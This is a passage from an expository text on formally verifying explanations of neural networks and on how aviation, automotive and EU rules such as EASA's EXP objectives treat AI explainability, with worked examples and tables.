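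Language raises the same difficulty because a word's effect depends on the words around it. A model with one fixed weight per word could not represent how "not" changes the effect of "safe". Training on masked text, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, can make a model's attributions testable, but the calculation behind each answer is still far too long for a person to follow.

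## Can an explanation be proved correct?

A sufficient explanation is a set of input features that, once fixed, guarantees the model's output however the other features vary within stated limits. If the pixels on a pedestrian's head are a sufficient explanation for the answer "pedestrian", no permitted change to the rest of the image can alter that answer. A computer can prove or refute this claim without anyone judging whether the explanation looks sensible. A heatmap, by contrast, is hard to prove right or wrong because it contains no definite claim about the network.

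In symbols, let f be the model, x the input and B the set of inputs that the limits allow. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation of f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B that has the same values as x on the features in S

The full set of features is always a sufficient explanation, because fixing every feature leaves nothing to change. Researchers therefore look for a minimal explanation, which stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, or a smallest one, which has the fewest features of any sufficient explanation. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that one input may have several such explanations.

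### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Suppose that a classifier checks four features, each either visible (1) or hidden (0), and reports a pedestrian if

4 × head + 2 × arms + 2 × legs + 1 × pavement ≥ 4

All four are visible in the image, so the score is 9. Every weight is positive, so the worst that can happen to the features outside an explanation is that they all disappear. To test a set of features, we only need to add up their weights:

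| Fixed features | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| head | 4 | yes |
| arms | 2 | no |
| legs | 2 | no |
| pavement | 1 | no |
| arms, legs | 4 | yes |
| arms, pavement | 3 | no |
| legs, pavement | 3 | no |

The head alone is the smallest explanation. The arms and legs together are also a minimal explanation, since neither is enough without the other. No minimal explanation includes the pavement, and checking all 16 possible inputs confirms that the pavement never changes the answer. A feature attribution that reported the weights would still have given the pavement some influence.

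An image has too many sets of pixels to test them all, so Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, start with all the features fixed and try to free them one at a time. They leave a feature free if the output is still guaranteed, and otherwise fix it again. One pass is enough, because later steps only free more features, so a feature that was needed earlier is still needed at the end.

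The result is always minimal, but it depends on the order in which we try the features. If we try the head first, the other three features still add up to 5, so we can free the head. We must then keep the arms and legs, but we can free the pavement. If we try the head last, only the head remains.

### Putting the question to a verifier

The worst case is not obvious in a neural network, so the tool checks each step with a verifier, the kind of program that Cheng and colleagues used to bound a car's leftward speed. The verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning a permitted input that keeps the fixed features but gets a different output. The feature under test must stay fixed if the verifier finds one, but can vary if the verifier proves that none exists.

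To make this possible, Ignatiev and colleagues translate every neuron into equations. A ReLU neuron outputs y = max(0, a), where a is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. This is the same as

a = y − s, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and either y = 0 or s = 0

If a is 3, then y is 3 and s is 0. If a is −2, then y is 0 and s is 2. The "either … or" is the same branching that made full MC/DC coverage impractical, because 20 neurons can create 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

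The first networks were therefore tiny, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On tables with 9 to 32 features, the better of two solvers found a minimal explanation in under a second on average, and the explanations kept about 60% of the features. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell apart only two digits, finding a minimal explanation took about 53 seconds, and the explanation kept 64% of the pixels. The tool did not find a smallest explanation for any digit within an hour.

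The order in which the tool processed the pixels also affected how useful its explanations were. When it worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues call such an explanation logically correct but concede that it gives a user no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave more natural results.

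### Words and road signs

The limits on the free features matter as much as their order. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) studied networks that classify texts as positive or negative. If every free word could become any other word, the only sufficient explanation would usually be the whole text, so they let each free word change only within a region around it. The network represents words as lists of numbers, and the region is usually the smallest box that contains the word's nearest neighbours.

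Their largest networks had six layers and 20,000 parameters, and the texts had up to 100 words. For the review "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", one algorithm ran for 0.44 seconds and another for 115. Searching for counterexamples with quick attacks before calling the verifier cut the 115 seconds to about 10. Without this step, the slower algorithm had not finished after two hours on some other short texts.

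La Malfa and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as a director's name, can alter it. They prove that this happens exactly when every sufficient explanation contains a protected word, and they found film reviews for which every such explanation contained a proper name. An assessor could similarly prove whether changing a hospital's watermark can alter the decision on a given scan, by fixing every other pixel, letting the watermark vary and running the verifier once.

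*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the approach to larger images. It lets each free pixel change by at most a chosen amount, ε. It measures how much the network's confidence changes when each pixel is altered alone, then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. In a nine-pixel illustration, pixels 1, 2 and 3 can vary together, but the verifier finds a counterexample when pixel 4 is added, and another when pixel 5 is added instead. Pixels 6, 7 and 9 can also be freed but pixel 8 cannot, so the explanation is pixels 4, 5 and 8. Each of these comes with an altered image that shows how the answer could change.

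For handwritten digits, with ε at 5%, explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds. For traffic signs, with ε at 0.5%, they averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. Wu and colleagues compared these explanations with those from Anchors, a popular method that looks for features that are almost always enough to preserve the network's answer in random tests. Anchors was faster, taking 13 seconds for digits and 26 for signs, but its explanations were larger. When each Anchors explanation was placed over 1,000 other images, 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for signs preserved the network's answer every time.

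The proven explanations sometimes include pixels that people would leave out. For a handwritten 2, *VeriX* marks parts of the black background as well as the white stroke, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. The RICC measure of interpretation precision would give a heatmap a lower score for marking that background, even though the network depends on it.

However, a correct explanation may contain no useful information. For one image of a 0, changing any or all of the pixels by up to 1% each could not alter the network's answer, so the smallest sufficient explanation was the empty set. With a larger ε, the explanation includes pixels again, and Wu and colleagues leave the choice of ε to the user. The writers of a standard would need to justify the ε they chose, as they would the threshold for a RICC score.

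### Larger networks, partial answers

Verifiers often run out of time on large networks. The tool can then keep any feature that the verifier could not settle, so the explanation stays correct but gets longer. When Wu and colleagues switched to a faster, approximate verifier, the average explanation for a digit grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the time fell only from 175 seconds to 106.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports the same problem on a much larger scale. For one digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, the ordinary method kept so many pixels that the explanation was of little use. The paper therefore divides the features into three groups: those proved irrelevant, those for which the verifier found a counterexample, and those it could not settle. The second group was small and showed a recognisable way of turning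 the digit into another. But the guarantee requires fixing the unsettled pixels as well, so the proof does not cover the small, readable group alone.

Another way to save time is to explain a simpler network first. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) builds a smaller, abstract version of the network such that any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The explanation may be longer than necessary, so the method gradually restores detail to the network and shortens the explanation. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) extends *VeriX* to produce shorter explanations in less time.

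A probabilistic guarantee takes even less computation. Anchors estimates an explanation's precision, which is the probability that the output stays the same when the other features change at random. For one type of network and a collection of film reviews, La Malfa and colleagues measured an average precision of 99.6%, but only 12.5% of the explanations were sufficient in the strict sense. For another type, precision was 99.5% and no explanation was strictly sufficient. Precision can be this high without strict sufficiency because a single exception among countless possible changes breaks a worst-case guarantee but barely lowers precision.

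The right guarantee for certification depends on the claim. The formula used to test the probability of failure on demand can also test precision, but the result depends on how closely the random changes to the input match those met in use. A worst-case proof doesn't need this assumption, but it may fail because of an input that never occurs. For example, the boxes that La Malfa and colleagues use contain points that do not correspond to any word.

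### Stable explanations and true ones

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification for neural networks, describes a robust explanation as one that stays the same when the input changes slightly. It then presents sufficient explanations as the way to achieve this. But a sufficient explanation guarantees that the output stays the same, while the explanation itself may change. In the worked example, a small change in the order of the features changes the explanation from "head" to "arms and legs", and both explanations are true.

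A stability guarantee is a proven upper limit on max-sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues' term for the most that a small change in the input can change the explanation. Sampling cannot prove such a limit because it may miss the worst case.

Averaging is one way to get such a limit. Suppose that a method gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and that an engineer averages the heatmaps of many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. Two images a distance d apart produce largely overlapping collections of noisy copies, so the average score of any pixel can differ between them by at most

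2N(d / 2σ) − 1

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, N(0.1) is 0.5398 and the limit is 0.08. (A real average uses a finite number of copies, which adds a margin of error.)

The derivation uses no information about the network and would hold equally for an edge detector, so the certificate is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network. The certificate can still rule out explanations that change abruptly when the camera image flickers.

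### Ranking models by how hard they are to explain

The long run times reflect a mathematical difference between types of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses that difference to define "less interpretable". For each type of model, the paper classifies the problem of answering a question that an explanation should answer by how the work grows with the size of the model. One type of model is more interpretable than another, for that question, if its problem belongs to an easier class.

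Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows how to always find one quickly. For coNP-complete problems, it can check a counterexample quickly, but proving that none exists may take a very long time. Experts believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

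| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The third question is easy to answer for linear models because we can take the features with the most influence first, as with the head in the worked example. For networks, even checking a proposed explanation is hard, and finding a small one is harder.

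This definition can be applied without annotators or volunteers, and it matches the common belief that networks are less interpretable than trees and linear models. It also supports Lipton's view that interpretability is not a single property, since the ranking of trees and linear models reverses between the third and fourth questions. Barceló and colleagues also use a finer analysis to show that, under a standard kind of assumption about complexity, the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

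The definition is of little use as a score for a product, though. It compares whole classes of models in the worst case, so it cannot distinguish between two particular networks, and it measures a computer's work instead of a person's understanding. A decision tree with a million end points belongs to the easier class, although nobody could understand it. Ignatiev's 20-neuron networks belong to the harder class, but took seconds to explain. Barceló and colleagues present their results as a study of how well a formal notion matches what people already believe, and do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability.

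### Short proofs as a sign of understanding

Sufficient explanations deal with one input at a time. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves how accurate a model is over all its inputs. It shortens the proofs by using mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to identify the internal features and computations that produce a network's behaviour.

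Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92% over all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs.

They examined the weights and worked out how the models do it. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each item in the input contributes to the answer. In these models, the attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and the model then copies the numbers it attends to. When the input is 7, 12, 40 and 41, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the model outputs 41.

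Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. The most obvious strategy is to run the model on every input. A second uses the model's structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, since a model that gets the relevant simple cases right must also get the mixed ones right. The other 100 strategies replace parts of the calculation with approximations based on the mechanism, and assume that whatever the approximation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible.

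| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Approximate with the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the structure assumed in the proof. The last row omits a refinement based on the fact that some parts of the calculation hardly vary with certain inputs. This refinement doubles the proven accuracy with a proof of about the same length.

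Proof length is a candidate measure of understanding because someone who knows a model's mechanism can cover many inputs with one argument instead of checking every input. Length has to be considered together with the tightness of the bound, since even an empty proof shows that accuracy is at least zero. The bound will be looser if the supposed mechanism is wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for judging both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

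Gross and colleagues found some evidence for the link with faithfulness. Several proof strategies treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. Proven accuracy was higher in models where this was closer to true, even among proofs of the same length. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how close it was to true accounted for 41% of the variation in proven accuracy.

Anyone can count the steps in a finished proof, but someone may later find a shorter one. The length therefore reflects how much people have understood so far, and a long proof does not show that the model is hard to interpret. A reader can also check a proof without understanding the model.

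The bounds also loosen quickly. If all inputs are equally likely, a proven accuracy of 95.31% means a probability of failure on demand of at most 4.69%, nearly 60 times the true figure of 0.08%. A proof that approximates several parts of the network must assume that all the small errors combine in the worst way, and the guaranteed accuracy can fall almost to zero. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle for larger models, and suggest settling for typical errors instead of worst-case ones. They also acknowledge that their proofs revealed nothing fundamentally new about these models.

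### Circuits that provably match the network

Researchers often explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to produce it. They test the circuit by fixing the values of everything outside it and checking on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then uses a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other over a whole region of inputs.

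They tried this on small image networks, including one for aircraft taxiing. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling matched the network throughout the region, compared with all of those found with the verifier. The verifier's circuits were only slightly larger. For colour photographs, for example, the average rose from 16 to 19 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern. Finding each circuit took three to 50 minutes with the verifier and less than a second with sampling.

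Making a circuit as small as possible is harder than shortening a list of pixels, because adding a component can break a circuit. Suppose one component computes the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps all three, even though the first would be enough on its own. Hadad and colleagues prove that this search avoids the problem if the circuit must also work for a suitable range of values in the parts of the network outside it. Their method depends on verifiers, which they say are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

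### What an authority could certify

The taxiing system that Wu and colleagues studied shows how narrow these guarantees are. A network takes a 27-by-54-pixel image from a camera on the wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line. For each of several images, *VeriX* marks pixels on the lines and near the bottom. The proof guarantees that if those pixels stay the same and the others change by up to 5%, the estimate will move by no more than a set amount.

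Wu and colleagues conclude that modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, will not compromise taxiing. The proof does not establish this, because a change in brightness affects every pixel, including those the proof holds fixed. The proof also concerns the network's estimate, not the aircraft's true position, so a wrong estimate can have a correct explanation. In one image, the aircraft was 1.75 metres from the line and the network estimated 1.55.

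An authority could therefore certify the explanation of that image, and a circuit proof would let it certify a simplified description of the network over a region of similar images. A proof like those of Gross and colleagues would let it certify the model's accuracy over a defined set of inputs, which is much closer to a conventional safety requirement. But their tightest proof worked by trying every input and required no understanding of the mechanism. To argue from proven accuracy to safety, the applicant would still have to show that the inputs represent real taxiways and that the rest of the aircraft can cope with the remaining errors. A claim that pilots understand the network would require a trial in which they see the marked pixels and try to predict when the estimate will be wrong.

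## What do safety rules and standards ask for?

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to make claims about what pilots and other people can understand. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess" and gives 19 objectives for it, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19.

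EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. "Reliable" covers faithfulness, and the rest of the definition is about the recipient's needs.

EASA wrote the concept paper to show applicants what they may have to do. The paper is not law, but EASA can refer to it in a particular certification project. Meeting every objective does not guarantee approval.

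Much of the groundwork came from a project that EASA ran in 2020 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing a network to spot other aircraft. The project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), proposes surveying the available techniques and then identifying which gaps in "learning assurance" they could fill.

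EASA uses learning assurance in place of tracing requirements to code. Learning assurance is planned work on the data, the training and the tests, which should show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. Issue 02 makes it a precondition for explainability, because explaining a network is impractical if nobody has confidence in its performance. But EASA concedes that learning assurance may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex network, and explanations are supposed to provide the missing information.

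### Who needs an explanation

EASA divides explainability in two. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need to know in detail how the system works. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. How much the users need depends on how much authority the system has:

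| Level | EASA's example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | a display that helps pilots see other aircraft | nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | an assistant that suggests where to divert | enough to make the decision |
| 2A | an assistant that sets up the aircraft for landing | enough to work with the system |
| 2B | a virtual co-pilot | enough to discuss and agree on a plan |
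| 3A | drones that one person supervises from the ground | enough to override the system |
| 3B | a flight without any human involvement | none, because there is no user |

A perception network that only draws the pilot's attention to other aircraft may need no operational explanation, because it belongs to Level 1A, where EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient. Those rules aim to prevent crew errors and to help crews recover from them. At Level 3B, where the system has the most authority, there is nobody on board or on the ground to receive an operational explanation. Engineers, authorities and investigators need explanations at every level, and EASA expects to adjust the objectives for these explanations mainly according to how dangerous a failure would be.

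### Explanations for engineers and authorities

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists who needs explanations besides the users, with their roles and expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each group needs. At a minimum, EASA expects explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, to help detect remaining bias, and to support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviours.

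Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document the methods that meet these needs. Some methods explain the whole network, for example by finding the images that activate a given neuron most strongly. Others explain a single output, for example with a heatmap or with a simple model that approximates the network near one input. EASA calls its list illustrative and expects better methods to emerge from research.

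EXP-03 leaves much to the authority's judgement. EASA does not ask for any specific check of faithfulness, such as Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so an applicant could document guided backpropagation, which did badly in that test. An inspector could still object that the method does not meet the needs listed under EXP-02, but would have to explain why.

Showing that a network has no unintended behaviours is also an ambitious goal for explanations. Explaining a thousand outputs may reveal an unwanted behaviour, but only a formal proof can rule one out for inputs that nobody examined.

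### Confidence, monitoring and recording

The next six objectives are more like ordinary engineering requirements. EXP-04 says that the system should indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty. An inspector can test such an indication by comparing it with results. Suppose that a network makes 1,000 independent runway detections with a stated confidence of 95%. If the figure is accurate, about 950 detections should be correct, with a standard deviation of

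√(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 6.9

A count of 900 would be more than seven standard deviations too low, so the inspector could conclude that the network was overconfident.

A network can also report high confidence on unfamiliar images, as the retina project with the dependability kit showed. EASA therefore also asks for a monitor that checks whether inputs stay within the operational design domain, the conditions the developers designed the network for (EXP-05). The monitor should check the distribution of inputs as well as their range. For example, rain and low sun may each be within the permitted range, while the training data contains almost no images with both. EASA also asks for monitors on the outputs (EXP-06) and on the stated confidence (EXP-07).

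EXP-08 requires the system's records to include what these monitors report, and EXP-09 covers recording in general. Recording should start automatically no later than the system does, and the data should be enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs around any departure from expected behaviour. EASA intends the records to help airlines watch for unsafe use, manufacturers look for gradual changes in the inputs, and official investigators reconstruct accidents. For accidents involving an airborne system, the memory should survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power.

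These records could be more useful to an investigator than a heatmap made during the flight. If the weights are fixed, the investigator can rerun the network on the recorded images, change one thing at a time and see when the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues' results support this kind of direct test over attributions.

Some of the six objectives arguably do not concern interpretability. A confidence score helps a pilot judge how far to rely on an output, but does not explain the output. Recorders helped investigators explain accidents long before aircraft carried neural networks. EASA uses "explainability" broadly, which makes explainability easier to inspect because the term covers functions that engineers can test even if no one understands what the network has learned.

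EASA also says which objectives apply again when a manufacturer reuses an approved network. For a new application, all nine apply again. For a new installation or development environment, EXP-03 to EXP-09 apply, so the manufacturer has to look again at its explanation methods. For new hardware, only EXP-04 to EXP-09 apply.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

EASA writes that explainability must be "operationalised" before anyone can measure it or assess it in practice. It proposes doing this through five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The applicant must first decide which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10).

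For EASA, understandability means that users receive explanations in a clear and unambiguous form (EXP-11). They should perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task and be able to act on it. A heatmap would not meet this standard if a pilot could see which pixels were red but didn't know what to do next.

Relevance has the most useful definition of the five. An explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). If an assistant recommends a diversion airport, for example, the explanation might include the goal, the weather data the assistant used, the weight it gave each factor and how it traded cost against risk.

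An experiment could test this definition by having pilots examine 50 good recommendations and 50 bad ones, with and without explanations. Suppose that without explanations, they reject 30 of the bad ones and 5 of the good ones, and that with explanations, they reject 42 of the bad ones and still 5 of the good ones. The explanations have raised the share of errors caught from 60% to 84% without making pilots more suspicious of good advice. If pilots with explanations rejected only 20 of the bad recommendations, the explanations would have made the flight less safe by persuading pilots to accept more bad advice. EASA does not prescribe such a trial or say how large an improvement would be enough.

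A trial like this also measures an explanation's relevance separately from its effect on trust. EASA lists building trust as one purpose of operational explainability, but recognises that some useful explanations will not increase it, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning.

Level of abstraction is the amount of detail in an explanation. The applicant should set it according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system (EXP-13), and users should be able to adjust it where the system allows customisation (EXP-14). A novice may need more detail than an expert, and a pilot in an emergency can absorb very little. EASA reasons that users who trust the system may accept less detailed explanations, but this is more worrying because a pilot who trusts the system too much is the most likely to miss an error.

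Under EASA's two timeliness objectives, the applicant should define when explanations will be available (EXP-15) and let users ask for more (EXP-16). If a system can lower the undercarriage, for instance, it should tell the crew first, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come afterwards.

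EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", because they can use that knowledge to work out why the system did something. This adds no workload through the display, but the explanation is the pilot's own guess. A simulatability test with trained pilots could show how good those guesses are.

EASA devotes one sentence to validity: for each relevant output, the applicant should ensure that the specified explanation is valid (EXP-17). This is the closest EASA comes to requiring faithfulness. For many other objectives, Issue 02 describes an "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence EASA would expect to accept, but it describes none for EXP-17. The omission is understandable, given the conflicts between criteria that Shanklin and colleagues found, but it leaves the applicant to choose a criterion and justify it.

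The last two objectives concern monitoring. User training should include procedures for responding to the monitors' warnings (EXP-18), and users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19).

### What an inspector can check

EASA does not sort its objectives by how easy they are to verify, but they fall into fairly clear groups:

| Objectives | Subject | What an inspector can establish |
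|---|---|---|
| EXP-01, 02, 10 | who needs explanations, and of what | that the lists exist; their completeness is a judgement |
| EXP-03 | explanation methods | that the applicant has documented them; their suitability is a judgement |
| EXP-04 | confidence | whether stated confidence matches results |
| EXP-05 to 07 | monitoring | whether the monitors react to inputs and outputs beyond the limits |
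| EXP-08, 09 | recording | whether someone can retrieve the data and replay events |
| EXP-11, 12 | understandability and relevance | how users perform in a trial, if the applicant runs one |
| EXP-13, 15 | detail and timing | that the applicant has defined them; whether they are right is a judgement |
| EXP-14, 16 | adjusting detail, asking for more | whether the functions work |
| EXP-17 | validity | nothing definite until someone fixes a criterion |
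| EXP-18, 19 | procedures and warnings | whether they exist and arrive in time |

None of the 19 objectives contains a numerical threshold. The applicant specifies the limits for monitoring and confidence, so an inspector can check whether the system stays within them but needs separate reasons to accept the limits themselves.

The contrast with learning assurance is instructive. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists quantifiable generalisation bounds among EASA's requirements. Such a bound limits how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than in tests. In a simple case, with n independent test images that played no part in training, the true error rate exceeds the observed one by no more than

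√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with confidence 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this margin is √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 0.012. A network that misclassified 1% of the test images would therefore have a true error rate of at most about 2.2%, provided that the images represent those met in flight. An authority can compare this figure with the rate that the aircraft can tolerate. EASA asks for no comparable calculation of how much an explanation reduces the risk.

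### From guidance to rules

EASA began to turn the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for comments. The second notice is to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's plan for the whole task covers many of these, including rules on pilot licensing, air traffic management, aerodromes and ground handling.

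In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade magazine article on the proposal, EASA names explainability as one element of the framework, alongside technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. EASA says operators need explainability to understand a system's limits and intervene safely. The requirements it describes most concretely are that organisations must define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. These requirements resemble the testable objectives in Issue 02 more than its objectives about understanding.

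The proposal also rules out systems that continue to learn while in use. Developers may retrain a network only offline and must introduce the new version through a controlled process. This makes explanations easier to rely on, because an explanation method checked on the approved network will not be applied to different weights without anyone noticing. EASA also intends to start by limiting how critical the functions given to AI may be.

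The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep networks, since no current method lets a person follow all of their processing. EASA's framework would allow such a network on an aircraft if the applicant supplied assurance, monitoring and explanations adequate for its purpose.

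On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous blogger's summary of the new text's opening chapters, reports that the text keeps the division between operational and development explainability. It also reports that EASA now calls the operational design domain a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant would show that the system produced an output under conditions it was designed for, instead of tracing the output to a rule. This is a weaker claim than an explanation, since a network can make a mistake on an ordinary image, but a monitor can check the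 claim on every flight.

For systems without a human supervisor, Proposed Issue 03 introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system takes over the monitoring. That system needs signals it can process, such as a confidence score or a warning that an input is outside the design domain, and could not use an explanation that helps a pilot. The testable objectives would therefore matter most at this level.

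EASA may also be widening what it covers under explainability. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show a plan to move a question about people's interaction with AI from the ethics assessment to the explainability objectives.

Issue 02 defined explainability by how the application produces its results. By September 2026, EASA was describing transparency and explainability to other countries' aviation authorities as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limits, assumptions and outputs (EASA, 2026). This summary appeared in a short conference paper and is not a new definition, but a manufacturer could meet much of it with good documentation, without explaining what happens inside the network.

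### The United States and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives explainability less prominence. Explainability is not among the seven guiding principles in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The principles include working within the existing aviation system, taking an incremental approach and using industry standards. Another is to avoid describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it.

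The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change in service, from "learning" AI, which does. Conventional assurance suits learned AI better, because the system that flies is the one engineers tested. EASA takes much the same position by proposing to forbid learning in service. However, Warwick reports in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* that the two agencies are struggling to harmonise their wider rules, because they make regulations in very different ways.

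A common technical standard would help. A joint group of EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American bodies that write many aviation standards, is preparing one under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives the standard's target date as December 2026. Like DO-178B, the new standard mainly concerns how engineers develop and verify a system.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also criticises the standard and EASA's proposal because neither has a criterion for when the document that governs an AI system is complete. EXP-01 and EXP-02 have a similar weakness, since an inspector can read the applicant's list of people who need explanations but has no rule for deciding whether anyone is missing.

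### Roads and general functional safety

For cars, the central standard is ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The developer defines criteria for acceptable risk, then gathers evidence from analysis and testing that the car meets them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes a similar approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers their safety requirements, data and testing, and the argument that they are safe.

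Interpretability analysis can help engineers search for hazards. If a heatmap suggests that a network relies on the pavement to recognise pedestrians, engineers can test whether it detects people standing on a motorway. They would then judge the car by how often it misses those people, without having to set an acceptable heatmap score.

Using the analysis as a pass/fail criterion in validation is harder. A manufacturer might declare that a network fails if less than 80% of the hot pixels lie on the pedestrian in any test image. It would have to fix the settings that affect the score and show that networks scoring below 80% are more dangerous than those scoring above it. A criterion tied to a specific hazard is easier to defend. For example, the manufacturer could require that the network still detect the pedestrian when the pavement is removed from the image. That test measures the network's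 behaviour, and the explanation is used only to suggest the test.

In functional safety generally, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) treats the degree of transparency and explainability as a risk factor. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods to make up the shortfall. In Class III, no known set of methods does so. An uninterpretable network could therefore still be in Class II if testing, monitoring and other measures compensated for its opacity.

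TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information for engineers but no requirements. Its multi-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to include requirements.

ISO and IEC have also published a specification on approaches to explainability and interpretability, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025). iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) lists regulators and auditors among its intended users, alongside developers, and suggests that they could use it to assess whether explanations are sufficient for compliance or safety. It provides a shared vocabulary and a range of methods, but whether an explanation is sufficient still depends on its purpose and who receives it.

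### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be transparent enough for its deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, and the provider is usually the company that developed it. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the circumstances in which the system may cause harm.

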